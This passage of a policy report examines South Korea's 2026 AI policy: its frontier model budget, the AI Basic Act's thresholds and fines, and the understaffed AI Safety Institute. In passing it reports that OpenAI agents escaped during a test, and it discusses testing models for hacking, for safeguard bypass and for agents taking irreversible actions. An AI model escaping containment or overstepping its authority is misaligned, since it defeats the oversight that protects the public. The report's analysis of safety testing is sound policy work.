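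A national frontier model is difficult to justify when companies can get nearly the same ability from a cheap model. In that case, the countries that gain most are those that put AI to use. A modest Korean model might still be worth having for sensitive data or for work in Korean.

It is unclear which of these worlds South Korea was in during autumn 2026. Progress was fast. The premium looked fairly small on general tests, where Kimi K3 was not far behind the best American model, but it was probably larger in hacking, where Anthropic restricted its strongest model. Winter-Levy and colleagues also warn that the pace of progress and the premium are linked, because progress that depends on huge amounts of computing power may widen the leader's advantage. A government can therefore have good reason to prepare for Chokepoint World without being sure it is coming, though a national frontier model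 may not be the best preparation.

### Four cheaper forms of protection

Open-weight models are the cheapest protection, because no government can recall a copy that a Korean organisation has already downloaded. Ukraine built its national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma, according to a Tony Blair Institute report that favours this approach. The Austrian institute oiip observes that open models have repeatedly closed the gap to the frontier within months. It concludes that, "for now", most countries can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without developing a frontier model. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, as Bae feared, the existing copies would keep working but fall further behind the frontier. Users would also have to check them for hidden faults.

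South Korea could align itself with the United States. Chatham House considers aligning this way the most rational option for some states that face acute security threats or already have close ties to a superpower. South Korea faces a threat from North Korea and is already an American ally. But junior partners have few options when the superpower's priorities change. Kim (2026), in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, sees a more active role for South Korea, using its factories and digital infrastructure to turn American models into working products.

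Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that middle powers pool their capacity for critical uses, since none of them can match the United States or China alone. The most ambitious version would be a joint frontier model. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to keep up with the Americans. The Korean frontier programme has less than 1 per cent of that. He doubts that a joint model will happen, because finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative project with no business case, under US pressure. A model a year or so behind would cost much less, as the Chinese have shown.

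Specialised and smaller national models offer some independence at a price South Korea can afford. *Against Comparative Advantage* recommends them as an always-available fallback, while access to American frontier models remains the priority. Leicht recommends much the same combination, with several import agreements so that no single supplier can cut off all of a country's access. The security model and the foundation model project could both serve as fallbacks. A capable model below the frontier is enough for most of the work a government must continue during a cut-off.

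Chips give South Korea a bargaining position that few other middle powers have. Ha Jung-woo, by then the standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, told the seminar on 1 October that the country needed frontier capability to secure an irreplaceable place in the global AI supply chain, iNews24 reported. But its memory chips already give it a place there that would be hard to fill. Winter-Levy and colleagues find this kind of leverage valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable in the dangerous ones.

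But leverage did not protect anyone in June. Samsung and SK hynix, whose memory goes into the data centres that run American models, lost access to Mythos along with everybody else. A threat to withhold memory would not have been very credible, because withholding it would have hurt the exports that Korean growth depended on and sent customers to Micron, an American competitor. Chips are more useful as part of an agreement reached in advance. Forethought proposes that countries host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, or invest in the companies themselves. South Korea was well placed to ask for such terms, because Anthropic and OpenAI would probably want much of the data-centre capacity that Korean companies were planning. To protect against another cutoff like June's, a guarantee would have to bind the American government as well as the companies.

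## Did Korea have safety measures to match its speed?

South Korea's safety measures only partly matched the speed of its AI development. By the autumn of 2026 the country had a general AI law in force and a public institute that tested models. But developers could release a new model without official approval, and only six people at the institute did the technical testing. For 2027 the science ministry planned to spend 224 times as much on AI performance and infrastructure as on safety.

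### What the AI Basic Act requires

The National Assembly adopted the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily (2026), South Korea was second, after the European Union, to enact a comprehensive AI law. The Act covers companies that develop AI and provide it to others, and companies that build products or services on that AI. It also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users. People who just use AI have no duties under the Act, and it exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

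The Act has three main sets of duties, and they apply to a Korean frontier model in different ways.

| Duty | When it applies | What the company must do | Would it bind a Korean frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Generative or high-impact AI | Tell users beforehand that a product uses AI, mark generated material, and clearly label realistic fakes | Yes, once a company offers it to users |
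| Safety | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that meet further conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to incidents, and report to the science ministry | Yes, if it is large and advanced enough |
| High-impact AI | Listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and loans | Manage risks, explain results where possible, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records | Only where a company uses it in those fields |

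The safety duty comes closest to Amodei's concerns. The government set the duty's threshold by decree, as a number of arithmetic operations used in training. The duty also has conditions on how advanced the technology is and how much risk it carries.

A rough calculation shows that the duty did not apply to Motif's model, the highest-scoring Korean model of August 2026. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, the 768 chips Motif used would need about ten years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and chips twice as fast would need five. The 10,000 or so processors that Bae wanted for a Mythos-class model would pass the threshold in about two months if each worked five times as fast as an H100.

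So the law did not affect Korea's existing models and would start to apply at about the level Bae wanted to reach. That fits his argument about followers quite well. But the threshold measures computing power, which is only a proxy for ability. A developer who learns from other people's models can get more ability out of the same number of chips, and could have a dangerous model that is still below the threshold.

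The Act also defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it. The safety duty is meant to cover a system's whole life, but a company could argue that the Act does not cover a model it has not yet provided to anyone. This gap is serious because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

### A fine of 30 million won

The science ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order a company to stop or correct it. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer who neglects the safety duty pays it only after disobeying an order. Bae put the cost of hardware for a Mythos-class model at 3.5 trillion won, so the fine would be less than 0.001 per cent of that cost.

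The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so companies could not be fined before late January 2027. This may be why, eight months after the Act took effect, Bae was still promising institutional preparations for carrying it out.

An order to stop would hurt a developer much more than the fine, and it is the closest thing in the Act to a way of slowing AI development. But the science minister, who also funds the models, would give that order. The Act does not require a licence before release or set a level of ability at which a developer must wait.

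The Act also covers Bae's four areas of concern unevenly. Its labelling rules deal with deepfakes directly, and its rules on high-impact AI protect people when an AI system helps decide whom to hire. A separate law covers privacy. The Act gives companies no duty towards workers they replace with AI.

### Six testers and five servers

The AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026 that the institute supplies evidence but does not license or stop releases. Companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict some of its functions.

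The institute also cannot require companies to let it examine a model. Kim said that companies do not give evaluators access just because the evaluators want it. He called access to models before release an unsolved problem, and wanted to obtain it through diplomacy and legislation as well as better testing. Amodei's plan, by contrast, would have placed evaluators permanently inside the companies.

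The safety evaluation office had only seven people, according to figures that the science ministry and the institute gave to Lee Jeong-heon, a ruling-party member of the National Assembly. 김 (2026) reported the figures on 28 September in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. One of the seven worked on law and norms. The other six tested whether models could help with hacking, give dangerous biological information or be prompted to bypass their safeguards.

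| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7 in the evaluation office, 6 of them technical | – | 8.9 billion won |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23.2 billion won |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, eventually about 200 | over 80 billion won |
| Britain | about 200 in all, over 100 of them technical | – | about 121.6 billion won |

The staff counts are not quite comparable. Kim Myung-joo gave another comparison on 1 October, saying that his institute had just over 20 regular employees and Britain about 200 evaluators, as 김 reported. The British institute itself reports a total staff of about 200. Britain had nearly ten times as many staff overall and more than 16 times as many technical staff, so the director's figures, if anything, understated the gap.

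Lee Jeong-heon wanted to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over hiring. He argued that the institute's place inside a larger research body made it hard to recruit specialists and to judge models independently. Britain's example supports only part of his argument, because its AI Security Institute is a strong testing body even though it is a directorate of the science ministry and has no legal independence. But independence matters more in Korea, because the Korean ministry is paying for the models that the institute has to test.

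The institute also had only five servers with graphics processors, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office said this was not enough to properly test models with trillions of parameters or models without safeguards. The British institute has priority access to £1.5 billion worth of national computing resources.

More servers would help Korean testers even if foreign companies withheld their best models, because anyone can test an open-weight model. The British AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Korean testers could therefore study nearly the latest hacking abilities. But attackers can download the same models, so the country has only a few months to prepare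 after an ability first appears in a frontier model.

In July, the American testing centre tested GLM-5.2 for hacking ability, biological risk and ways around its safeguards. The United States publishes the results of such tests.

### What the institute tested and what it planned

Despite its size, the institute carried out the safety evaluation for the foundation model project and took part in checks before Kakao and the National Assembly began using AI systems. It also studied the safety of agents with a research body in Singapore. Kim regarded the shift from responding to accidents to looking for weaknesses before release as the main achievement of the institute's first two years.

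A Korean tester can also find faults that foreign testers miss. Kim said that the same model may get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a good score abroad does not prove it is safe for Korean users. This would be a reason to have a national institute even if other countries had far better ones.

At the 1 October seminar he promised guidelines for developers and an evaluation platform by the end of the year. Some version of the platform already existed. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, described a visit to the institute in Seongnam, south of Seoul, where staff demonstrated a platform for testing models. Their tests covered cybersecurity, national security and what agents do on their own.

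Kim's other plans depended on money or cooperation from elsewhere. He had asked the government for a facility, cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could test their systems without letting a failure spread. This would address the July escape more directly than anything in the AI Basic Act, because it would protect the public while a model is still being tested. He also wanted a public portal, perhaps early in 2027, where people could report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right agency.

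The ministry and the institute had already launched a smaller scheme on 12 November, in which 80 members of the public, called "AI safety keepers", report errors and dangerous cases. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them on to the companies concerned.

Kim expected much more harm to people who had not used AI. High-school students were sitting the national university entrance exam on the day of the interview, and he pointed out that a candidate who cheats with camera glasses connected to AI takes a place from someone honest. An AI agent with too much authority could do similar damage without anyone intending it, by deleting files or spending money. Investigators would need logs of the agent's instructions and actions to find the cause. Kim proposed a procedure for obtaining such information from abroad when an accident there harms Korean users.

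Six weeks after his planned October meeting with the heads of foreign institutes, Kim still wanted other countries to recognise Korean test results so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in each market. He also still had no assured access to new models.

### How much did the government spend on the brake?

김 reported that Bae's post had paired the brake with an accelerator, and the ministry's budget plan allows a comparison of spending on the two. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reported figures that Lee Ju-hee, another ruling-party member of the Assembly, obtained from the ministry.

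The ministry planned to spend 9.43 trillion won in 2027. AI performance and infrastructure, including models, computing power and data, would get 6.149 trillion won, or 65.2 per cent of the budget. Safety and trust would get 27.4 billion won, or 0.3 per cent, for evaluation, red-teaming (attempts to break safeguards), measures against deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments.

The gap between performance and safety spending was widening. In 2023 the ministry had no budget classed as safety and trust. In 2024, the first year it had one, the ratio of performance to safety spending was 36 to 1. The 2027 plan raised performance spending by 116 per cent and safety spending by 36 per cent, which brought the ratio to 224 to 1. These growth rates imply that the ratio was about 141 to 1 in 2026.

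The ratio somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because chips cost much more than testers. Without a single 3.85 trillion won project to buy servers with graphics processors, the ratio would be about 84 to 1. Safety spending also doesn't necessarily have to rise in step with computing costs to keep a model safe. But the low cost of testing makes the small budget harder to excuse. One per cent of the server project would be 38.5 billion won, more than four times the institute's 2026 budget.

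The government sends its budget to the Assembly at the start of September, so it drew up the plan before Bae made his promise. It is fairer to judge him on what he did to change the plan. At the Assembly's audit of his ministry on 6 October, Lee Ju-hee asked whether the government was pressing only the accelerator, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The ministry said it would announce safety measures in December.

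### The seminar of 1 October

The National AI Strategy Committee held its seminar on speed control in Seoul two weeks after Bae's post. More than 70 people attended, including committee members and officials from the science ministry, the privacy regulator and the AI Safety Institute, according to ZDNet Korea. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice chair, conceded that progress in AI had made it more dangerous. He still thought it was more important to find a way for Korea to become a leading country, Park reported.

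Bae had promised that safeguards would develop as fast as AI. Lee Won-tae, who chairs the committee's special committee on security, went further and wanted verification, incident reporting and recovery to improve faster than the risk grows. Kim quoted him as saying, "Korea's AI clock can never stop."

Lee's version is stricter in two ways. It requires safeguards to improve faster than the danger grows, which would narrow any existing gap, while safeguards that only keep pace with development would leave it open. And because better foreign models also increase the risk to Koreans, the government would have to do more under his standard even in a year when Korean developers made no progress.

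The government could measure some of this by recording how quickly companies report an incident and how long a hospital or bank takes to recover from one. Measuring the growth of risk is much harder, and Lee did not explain what should happen if risk stayed ahead of safety measures. He also said that safety may be a condition of acceleration and not its opposite. If so, acceleration ought to stop at least sometimes when safety is inadequate.

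Choi Dae-sun, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, doubted that the existing rules could manage frontier AI. According to iNews24, he objected that the rules sort systems by field of use or computing power, while frontier models are becoming more general and less predictable. He had evidence from his own laboratory, where a model became much better at cybersecurity tasks when his team gave it an agent program that let it act.

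Connecting a finished model to tools requires no further training, so a company could make a system considerably more dangerous without bringing it closer to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Choi therefore wanted evaluators to test the whole system, including the agent. He also called for controls on misuse and for ways to block an agent's actions and trace accidents.

Kim Myung-joo agreed that question-and-answer tests are no longer enough. He said that to find out whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack, evaluators have to use a simulated environment and watch it look for a weakness, get into a system and reach its goal. Such tests use more computing power because they take longer and evaluators must repeat them. The institute had six testers and five servers, so it could run few of these tests. Kim wanted specialist private firms to do some of this testing.

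Kim Sung-hoon of Upstage argued for speed. Lee Han-ul, vice president of the security company AIM Intelligence, wanted Korea to be able to judge and control models without outside help, and said that Korean models should face independent evaluation too. His point is a useful addition to the usual discussions of AI sovereignty, since a model made by a Korean company can still be unsafe.

### Who would write the standards?

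Several people at the seminar feared that the big American companies would write their own safety standards and impose them on the rest of the world. Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru wanted countries to negotiate standards through the United Nations and the OECD. In September he had also proposed that Korea host a UN centre for AI.

An unnamed employee of a Korean model developer had raised the same worry two days after Amodei's essay, telling iNews24 that standards designed around the frontier laboratories could become a new barrier to latecomers. A rule that only the richest companies can afford to follow would protect those companies, even if it was not meant to.

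However, the frontier companies also know the most about how their models fail, so a standard written without them might miss the real dangers. If they wrote it alone, it might favor their own interests. Outside evaluators with good access could provide the missing knowledge. This is another reason for Korea to invest in testing, since a government without its own evaluators can contribute little beyond opinions.

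Kang Barom of Selectstar, a company that evaluates AI, suggested tests that fit international standards but reflect Korean language, culture and industry. He wanted developers to use red-teaming and outside checks before release and to keep monitoring their models afterwards. His company would profit from such rules, but the proposal is sound. Lee Jung-su, who heads the language-data company Flitto, admitted that the industry had put performance first and left verification for later.

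### Rights and participation

Some Korean critics thought the AI Basic Act was too weak before it took effect. At a workshop in Seoul in November 2025, Chang Yeo-kyung, who directs the Digital Justice Network, a civil-society group, opposed loosening the rules for the sake of business. She cited call-centre workers who had lost their jobs to AI, and teachers and students whose faces had appeared in pornographic deepfakes. Choi summarised the workshop for the Goethe-Institut in *Shaping AI*.

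Chang's main objection was that the Act regulates high-impact AI but bans nothing. It does not explicitly prohibit even biometric surveillance or systems that claim to recognise emotions. Responsibility for harm is spread across the developer, the company that bought the system and the user, so a victim may struggle to sue anyone. She wanted compulsory human rights assessments before each system's launch, full disclosure of data, and a legal procedure for complaints and explanations. Under the Act, companies are only asked to try to assess how high-impact AI affects basic rights.

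Her criticism concerns a different danger from Amodei's. A system far from the frontier can misjudge a job applicant, and slowing down the most capable models would not help that applicant. Bae's contrast between leaders and followers does not address this danger either, because unfair treatment by an AI system harms a Korean just as much when the country is in third place as when it leads.

Chang wanted the people affected by AI to have rights, not just the protection companies choose to give them. The October seminar shows why she might worry, since none of its seven named speakers came from a labour or civil-society group. They came from companies, a university, the institute and the committee itself. The 80 safety keepers can report problems, but they do not help decide how fast AI development should go.

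Yubeen Kwon, a doctoral student at Seoul National University, told the same workshop about Iruda, a Korean chatbot whose first version was withdrawn after a scandal over privacy and hate speech. It had been trained on private KakaoTalk messages collected through a dating-advice service. The public accepted the technology only after changes involving its makers, the market, regulators, users and ethical guidelines. Korean work on chatbots did not end with the withdrawal, so it is possible to stop one product without slowing the whole country's AI development.

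### Permitted use and lighter rules

Park Ji-hwan of ThinkforBL proposed that the country restrict the use of AI and leave research free. Kim Myung-joo's advice on agents suggests which uses to restrict. Kim distinguished mistakes that are easy to correct from actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money, and wanted a person to approve the hard-to-undo actions. Such a rule is easier to apply than one based on a model's general ability, and it would let companies use agents freely for most office work.

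Park also complained that the government trains people in AI, chips and security but has no proper programme for specialists in AI reliability. If that is right, the institute could not grow quickly with more money alone.

Others thought that Korean developers needed lighter rules. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, said that Korean models were not yet capable of escaping control to steal or destroy things, but that the country should still study alignment. Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition politician who had sponsored one of the first comprehensive AI bills, told The Asia Business Daily in July that a latecomer would struggle to compete under rules as strict as the leaders'. He leaned towards promoting the industry and wanted the Assembly to revise the Act at least once a year.

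Ahn did not share Bae's ambition, though. He thought it unrealistic for Korea to compete with the United States and China in general-purpose models, and preferred using foreign and open-source ones to build services for manufacturing and medicine. If Korea followed this advice, lighter rules for frontier models would matter little compared with the rules for high-impact AI, which cover the kind of services Ahn proposed.

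He proposed a more exact rule for deepfakes. His bill would require developers to put machine-readable marks in whatever their AI generates, and platforms and other businesses to add visible labels, so neither group could leave the labelling to the other. The bill would put a small burden on Korean companies, but it would give the country a working safeguard in one of the four areas Bae had named.

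## What did the government do after the post?

The government went ahead with everything Bae had promised to build. It continued the foundation model project and announced a separate and much larger frontier programme, and the National Assembly approved the money on 2 December. The government still had to choose the companies that would build the Korean frontier model.

### The money came before the debate

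Bae's ministry asked for money well before Amodei's essay. Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, said the ministry sent a first draft of its budget to the finance authorities on 29 May, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. The cabinet approved the full proposal on 1 September.

That proposal already contained the main parts of the frontier programme. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* listed 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 processors of Nvidia's Vera Rubin class and 800 billion won for high-quality data amounting to about a trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model learns from). Later reports put the programme's cost at either 4.6 or 4.7 trillion won, probably because they rounded the 4.65 trillion total of these two items differently.

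On 8 September, four days before the essay, officials said the ministry would invest 4.7 trillion won in a Korean model comparable to the world's frontier models. The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) quoted an official as saying that the exact details were still undecided. Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported the same evening that the money would come from a new Future Response Fund.

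When Bae wrote on 16 September that Korea had no room to slow down, he was defending a plan that the cabinet had approved two weeks earlier. His argument may be right, but it did not lead to the decision, and the slowdown debate did not make him reconsider the plan.

### Two weeks of doubt about the foundation model project

Bae had promised in the same post to continue the foundation model project. Within two weeks, Korean media reported that his ministry was reviewing the whole project, including whether to hold its final evaluation. The ministry was reportedly also considering a special purpose company, a firm set up for a single project, to develop a frontier model. In a statement that Nam quoted, the ministry said it recognised the need to concentrate its money on top-tier models but had not decided either question.

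This was awkward for LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, which had just begun the third stage of the competition. On the night of 29 September, Bae wrote on Facebook that the project would continue and the third evaluation would go ahead as planned. He thought Korea had to pursue frontier AI at the same time. He repeated his forecast that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could grow much wider, but said most industries needed models chosen for cost, speed, security and specialisation. He was now using the forecast to justify a second programme, having used it thirteen days earlier to argue against slowing down.

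The government explained its review by saying that American and Chinese models had advanced. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of the Assembly, replied the next day that those models had already been advancing when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, responded that the government and Korean companies agreed the competition had entered a completely different phase when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. He conceded that the tournament had stigmatised the companies it eliminated. He said the ministry had known of that risk but saw no other way to overcome its shortage of resources.

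Han has a good point about the target, since 95 per cent of the leaders' performance was always going to rise as the leaders improved. He is less fair about the means, because in 2025 the government had rented only about 3,000 chips for the first round, too few for a programme on the new scale.

### How the frontier programme would work

Ryu presented the plan to reporters on 2 October, and the newspapers published it on 5 October. According to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), the ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the Assembly passed the budget in December. Starting in February 2027, after the third evaluation of the foundation model project, it would choose whom to invest in. Development would start in March.

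The state would buy shares instead of giving grants. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reported that the ministry chose this method so the public could eventually share in the returns. The companies would have to match the state's investment with private money. The state-owned Korea Development Bank would examine the finances first because the state would become a shareholder.

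One way to hold the shares would be through a special purpose company, which could combine several of the country's developers in one firm led by an "anchor" company. Ryu said the ministry had not decided whether to set one up and had not yet seriously considered whether to admit foreign investors, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*.

Most of the money is for processors. The winner would get 10,000, while each team in the foundation model project gets about 1,000. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, reported in August that renting those 1,000 for six months costs about 40 billion won per team. The frontier programme's processors would cost 385 million won each, or about $285,000. These sums are not directly comparable, because the first is half a year's rent and the second would pay for newer equipment that should last for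 years.

The data budget works out to 800,000 won (about $590) per million tokens. Developers can collect ordinary web text for far less, so the ministry presumably has licensed or specially prepared material in mind.

Ryu said he had asked companies and experts whether the old method would work with more chips. They agreed that the country would have to stop spreading its resources over several teams. This is reasonable for training a very large model, which needs many processors working together. But concentrating resources also makes a mistake more damaging, because there would be no second team if the first one failed.

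### A lower target than "frontier"

In September the officials had spoken of a model on a par with the world's best, but in October Ryu called it unrealistic to aim to match American companies with enormous capital. He thought Korea could come close to China's top open-weight models with about 5 trillion won from the state and a similar amount from investors.

That would still be a large step, since even Motif 3 trailed China's Kimi K3 by 13 points in August. Ryu said a model as good as China's could solve a great many problems. He was also consulting experts on a specific goal that taxpayers would accept as worth the money, to replace the 95 per cent standard, which he called vague.

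But the new target does not fit well with Bae's argument. He had warned of a gap between countries with models close to AGI and countries without them. If the Chinese open-weight models are not close to AGI, a Korean model that matches them won't be either. If they are, Korean companies can already download them. The state would mainly be buying control over the model. That control would be more valuable if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, as Bae feared they would, but it is a narrower benefit than the one he described in September.

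The leaders' spending explains Ryu's caution. The state's 4.7 trillion won is about $3.5 billion, less than twice what Thinking Machines raised in its first funding round. Private investment might bring the Korean programme's total to 16 trillion won, or about $12 billion. That is roughly a tenth of what Leicht thought a group of democracies would need each year to keep up with the Americans.

By Korea's recent standards, however, the sum is very large. The state's share alone is about 230 times Kan and colleagues' estimate of Motif 3's computing cost. It is also more than five times the £500 million sovereign AI fund that Britain set up in 2026, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*.

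Other countries have made different choices. In November, a Singaporean official told a Korean audience that Singapore was not suited to developing frontier models and preferred to help the world's AI companies test and launch products there. In Paris on 2 December, the French developer Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML agreed to work together to obtain computing power for advanced European models. South Korea was trying something closer to the French plan, but mostly with its own companies and with far more public money.

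### Who decided?

The Assembly's annual audit of the ministry dealt more with who had decided to spend so much on a frontier model than with whether Korea should build one. On 6 October, Park Jeong-ha demanded the records. Bae said he had proposed the programme himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office. He said the work was still at the "ideation" stage and admitted that officials had not written up the minutes of some meetings (서, 2026, *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*).

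Park raised the subject again on 23 October. By then they were discussing a 16 trillion won project, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. Park feared that a company with so much capital would have a monopoly, and that the government would pressure businesses to contribute. Bae said that the president had not ordered the programme, and that he himself had handed over everything officially recorded. The finance authorities objected to releasing the May draft, but members of the Assembly could come and read it.

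Bae also said the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the two winners of the foundation model project. Each would then have received more than 10,000 processors instead of 1,000, so he expected accusations that the government was favouring particular companies. He therefore replaced the automatic award with an open call, and the grants with shares.

An open call addresses the charge of favouritism, at least if the criteria are clear. The change to shares addresses it less well, because a state has a stronger interest in a company's success when it owns part of the company than when it has given it a grant. Bae said that failure could seriously affect the whole economy. His ministry already had a conflict of interest as both funder and regulator, so the change would make that conflict worse.

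Shares could still give the government a practical way to apply the brake, because an investor can set conditions before paying, such as outside testing during training or a secure site for experiments with agents. In the questions and answers that iNews24 published from Ryu's briefing, the conditions concerned matching funds, financial checks and fair access for start-ups, and nobody asked about safety tests.

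The state's influence would depend on its share. If private investors put in 11 trillion won on equal terms, the state would own a little under a third of the company. The state would then find it easier to agree on safety conditions at the start than to impose them on the other owners later.

### Is there room for both?

The government says the two efforts have different purposes. The table compares them as officials described them in October.

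| | Foundation model project | Frontier programme |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A tournament that eliminates teams | An open call, then concentrated investment |
| State support | About 1,000 processors for each team, and data | About 4.7 trillion won in shares, mostly for 10,000 processors |
| Purpose | Wider use of AI in industry and public services | National security, cyber threats and major unsolved problems |
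| Performance | Closer to the world's leading open-weight models | Comparable with China's best open-weight models |
| Next step | Choice of two finalists in mid-February 2027 | Start of development in March 2027 |

The performance targets are strangely similar. The older project, the foundation model project, formally has the higher one, because it still aims for 95 per cent of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months. In September, even the best Chinese model fell short of that. A team that met this target would therefore have exceeded what Ryu wanted from a programme with ten times as many processors.

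Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, doubts that the older project will keep a separate role. He expects companies and public bodies to use a Korean frontier model instead once one exists. In Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, he wondered whether the government needed to continue the project "just to comply with the policy." He granted that the competition had advanced Korean technology, but thought it might be more effective to concentrate on the frontier.

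Bae's post of 29 September partly answers this. A factory that inspects parts thousands of times an hour may well prefer a small, cheap model that runs on its own machines. That is a reason to have small models, but not necessarily to train them in a separate national project, since the developer of a Korean frontier model could distill smaller ones from it. The case for a separate project is stronger as a way to give the country something to use until the frontier model is ready, and as insurance in case it never is.

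Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University had a more practical objection. He wanted the government to define what the frontier model should achieve and how long development should take. He also suggested that it consider upgrading the existing models and warned against paying twice for the same datasets. The ministry replied in general terms that it would link the projects so that the technology and people from one could support the other. Ryu said experts were discussing the goal. Another official, Choi Dong-won, said that under budget procedure, the ministry could not announce details until the Assembly approved the money.

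That was a fair excuse in October, but not after the vote on 2 December. The finished model has no date, so nobody can say which Chinese models it is supposed to match.

The timetable is also a problem for the three remaining teams. Applications for the frontier programme were to open in December, two months before the foundation model project names its finalists. A team would have to decide whether to apply, and perhaps find investors, without knowing if it would still be in the older competition. An AI industry expert who had served as a judge said the companies were bound to be confused.

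Reports also differed on what the finalists would receive. Nam understood that each would keep the 1,000 processors the government had promised for 2027, and could choose between joining the frontier programme and adapting its models for industry. In the answers that 안 published, Ryu said he was still considering whether to support them in the same way. He wanted to respect their expectations and perhaps give them some priority, but did not want this to distort how the government used the larger sum. Companies outside the project, including start-ups, would also be able to apply, so Motif and Naver may be able to return.

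By mid-October, 유 (2026) had pointed out in a reporter's column, *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, that the government had named the sum but had not made clear how it would select companies or what they could expect to gain. This is a serious gap because the programme relies on private investors for at least half of its money.

### The budget vote

President Lee presented the 2027 budget to the Assembly in early November. He promised 21.3 trillion won, or about $16 billion, for AI, chips and data centres, and 4.7 trillion for Korea's own model (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*).

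The main dispute in the Assembly was over the fund that was to pay for the frontier programme, not the programme itself. The Future Response Fund is supposed to even out swings in tax revenue and invest in the country's future. One of its five accounts can lend money and buy shares as well as give grants, so the ministry could plan to become an investor. On 26 November, six days before the deadline, Na Kyung-won of the People Power Party said her basic position was that the fund should be scrapped. She thought the country should repay its debts when it was earning well, the *Electronic Times* reported. Without the fund, the ministry would have needed another source of money for its largest AI project.

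The parties settled on 2 December. According to iNews24, the opposition accepted the fund in return for tighter control: the government may now change up to 20 per cent of its spending plans without a vote, instead of 30 per cent, and may use spare money to repay government bonds. The Assembly also cut the fund's project spending by 6.4 trillion won. According to Edaily's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026), much of the cut came from moving 11 projects, including child allowances and marriage and birth grants, into other parts of the budget.

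The government kept its funding for frontier AI. 박 (2026) reported in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* that the final budget gave 4.6 trillion won to processors, data and talent to begin work on a Korean model among the world's best. The ministry's AI budget stayed at the 9.4 trillion won it had requested before the slowdown debate.

The fund is financed by extra tax revenue from the chip boom, and its final size was 201.5 trillion won, according to 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*. A sharp slowdown in AI development abroad could therefore reduce chip sales and the tax revenue that pays for the frontier programme. The 2027 budget would not be affected, but a frontier developer needs new processors every few years, and 임 reported concern that the country would have to borrow if the extra revenue ended in 2029.

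*AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026), published the next day, reported that businesses and academics welcomed the budget but had some worries. Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, asked the government to publish its rules for allocating processors early and to reserve some processors for small companies and university laboratories. He also wanted public bodies to buy Korean AI services instead of building their own. Park Ji-hwan of ThinkforBL warned that pressure for quick results could favour large companies. Kim Kee-eung, who heads a national AI research centre, agreed that catching up mattered but asked the government not to forget the young researchers who would develop the next technology. Spending half of the ministry's AI money on one model makes all of these concerns harder to address.

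### The September promises in December

In the post, Bae named five programmes and four areas in need of safeguards, and promised an explanation "soon". The table shows where these stood at the start of December.

| Promise of 16 September | Position |
|---|---|
| Prepare institutions for the AI Basic Act | In progress. In November the government said it would adjust the Act to support innovation by companies |
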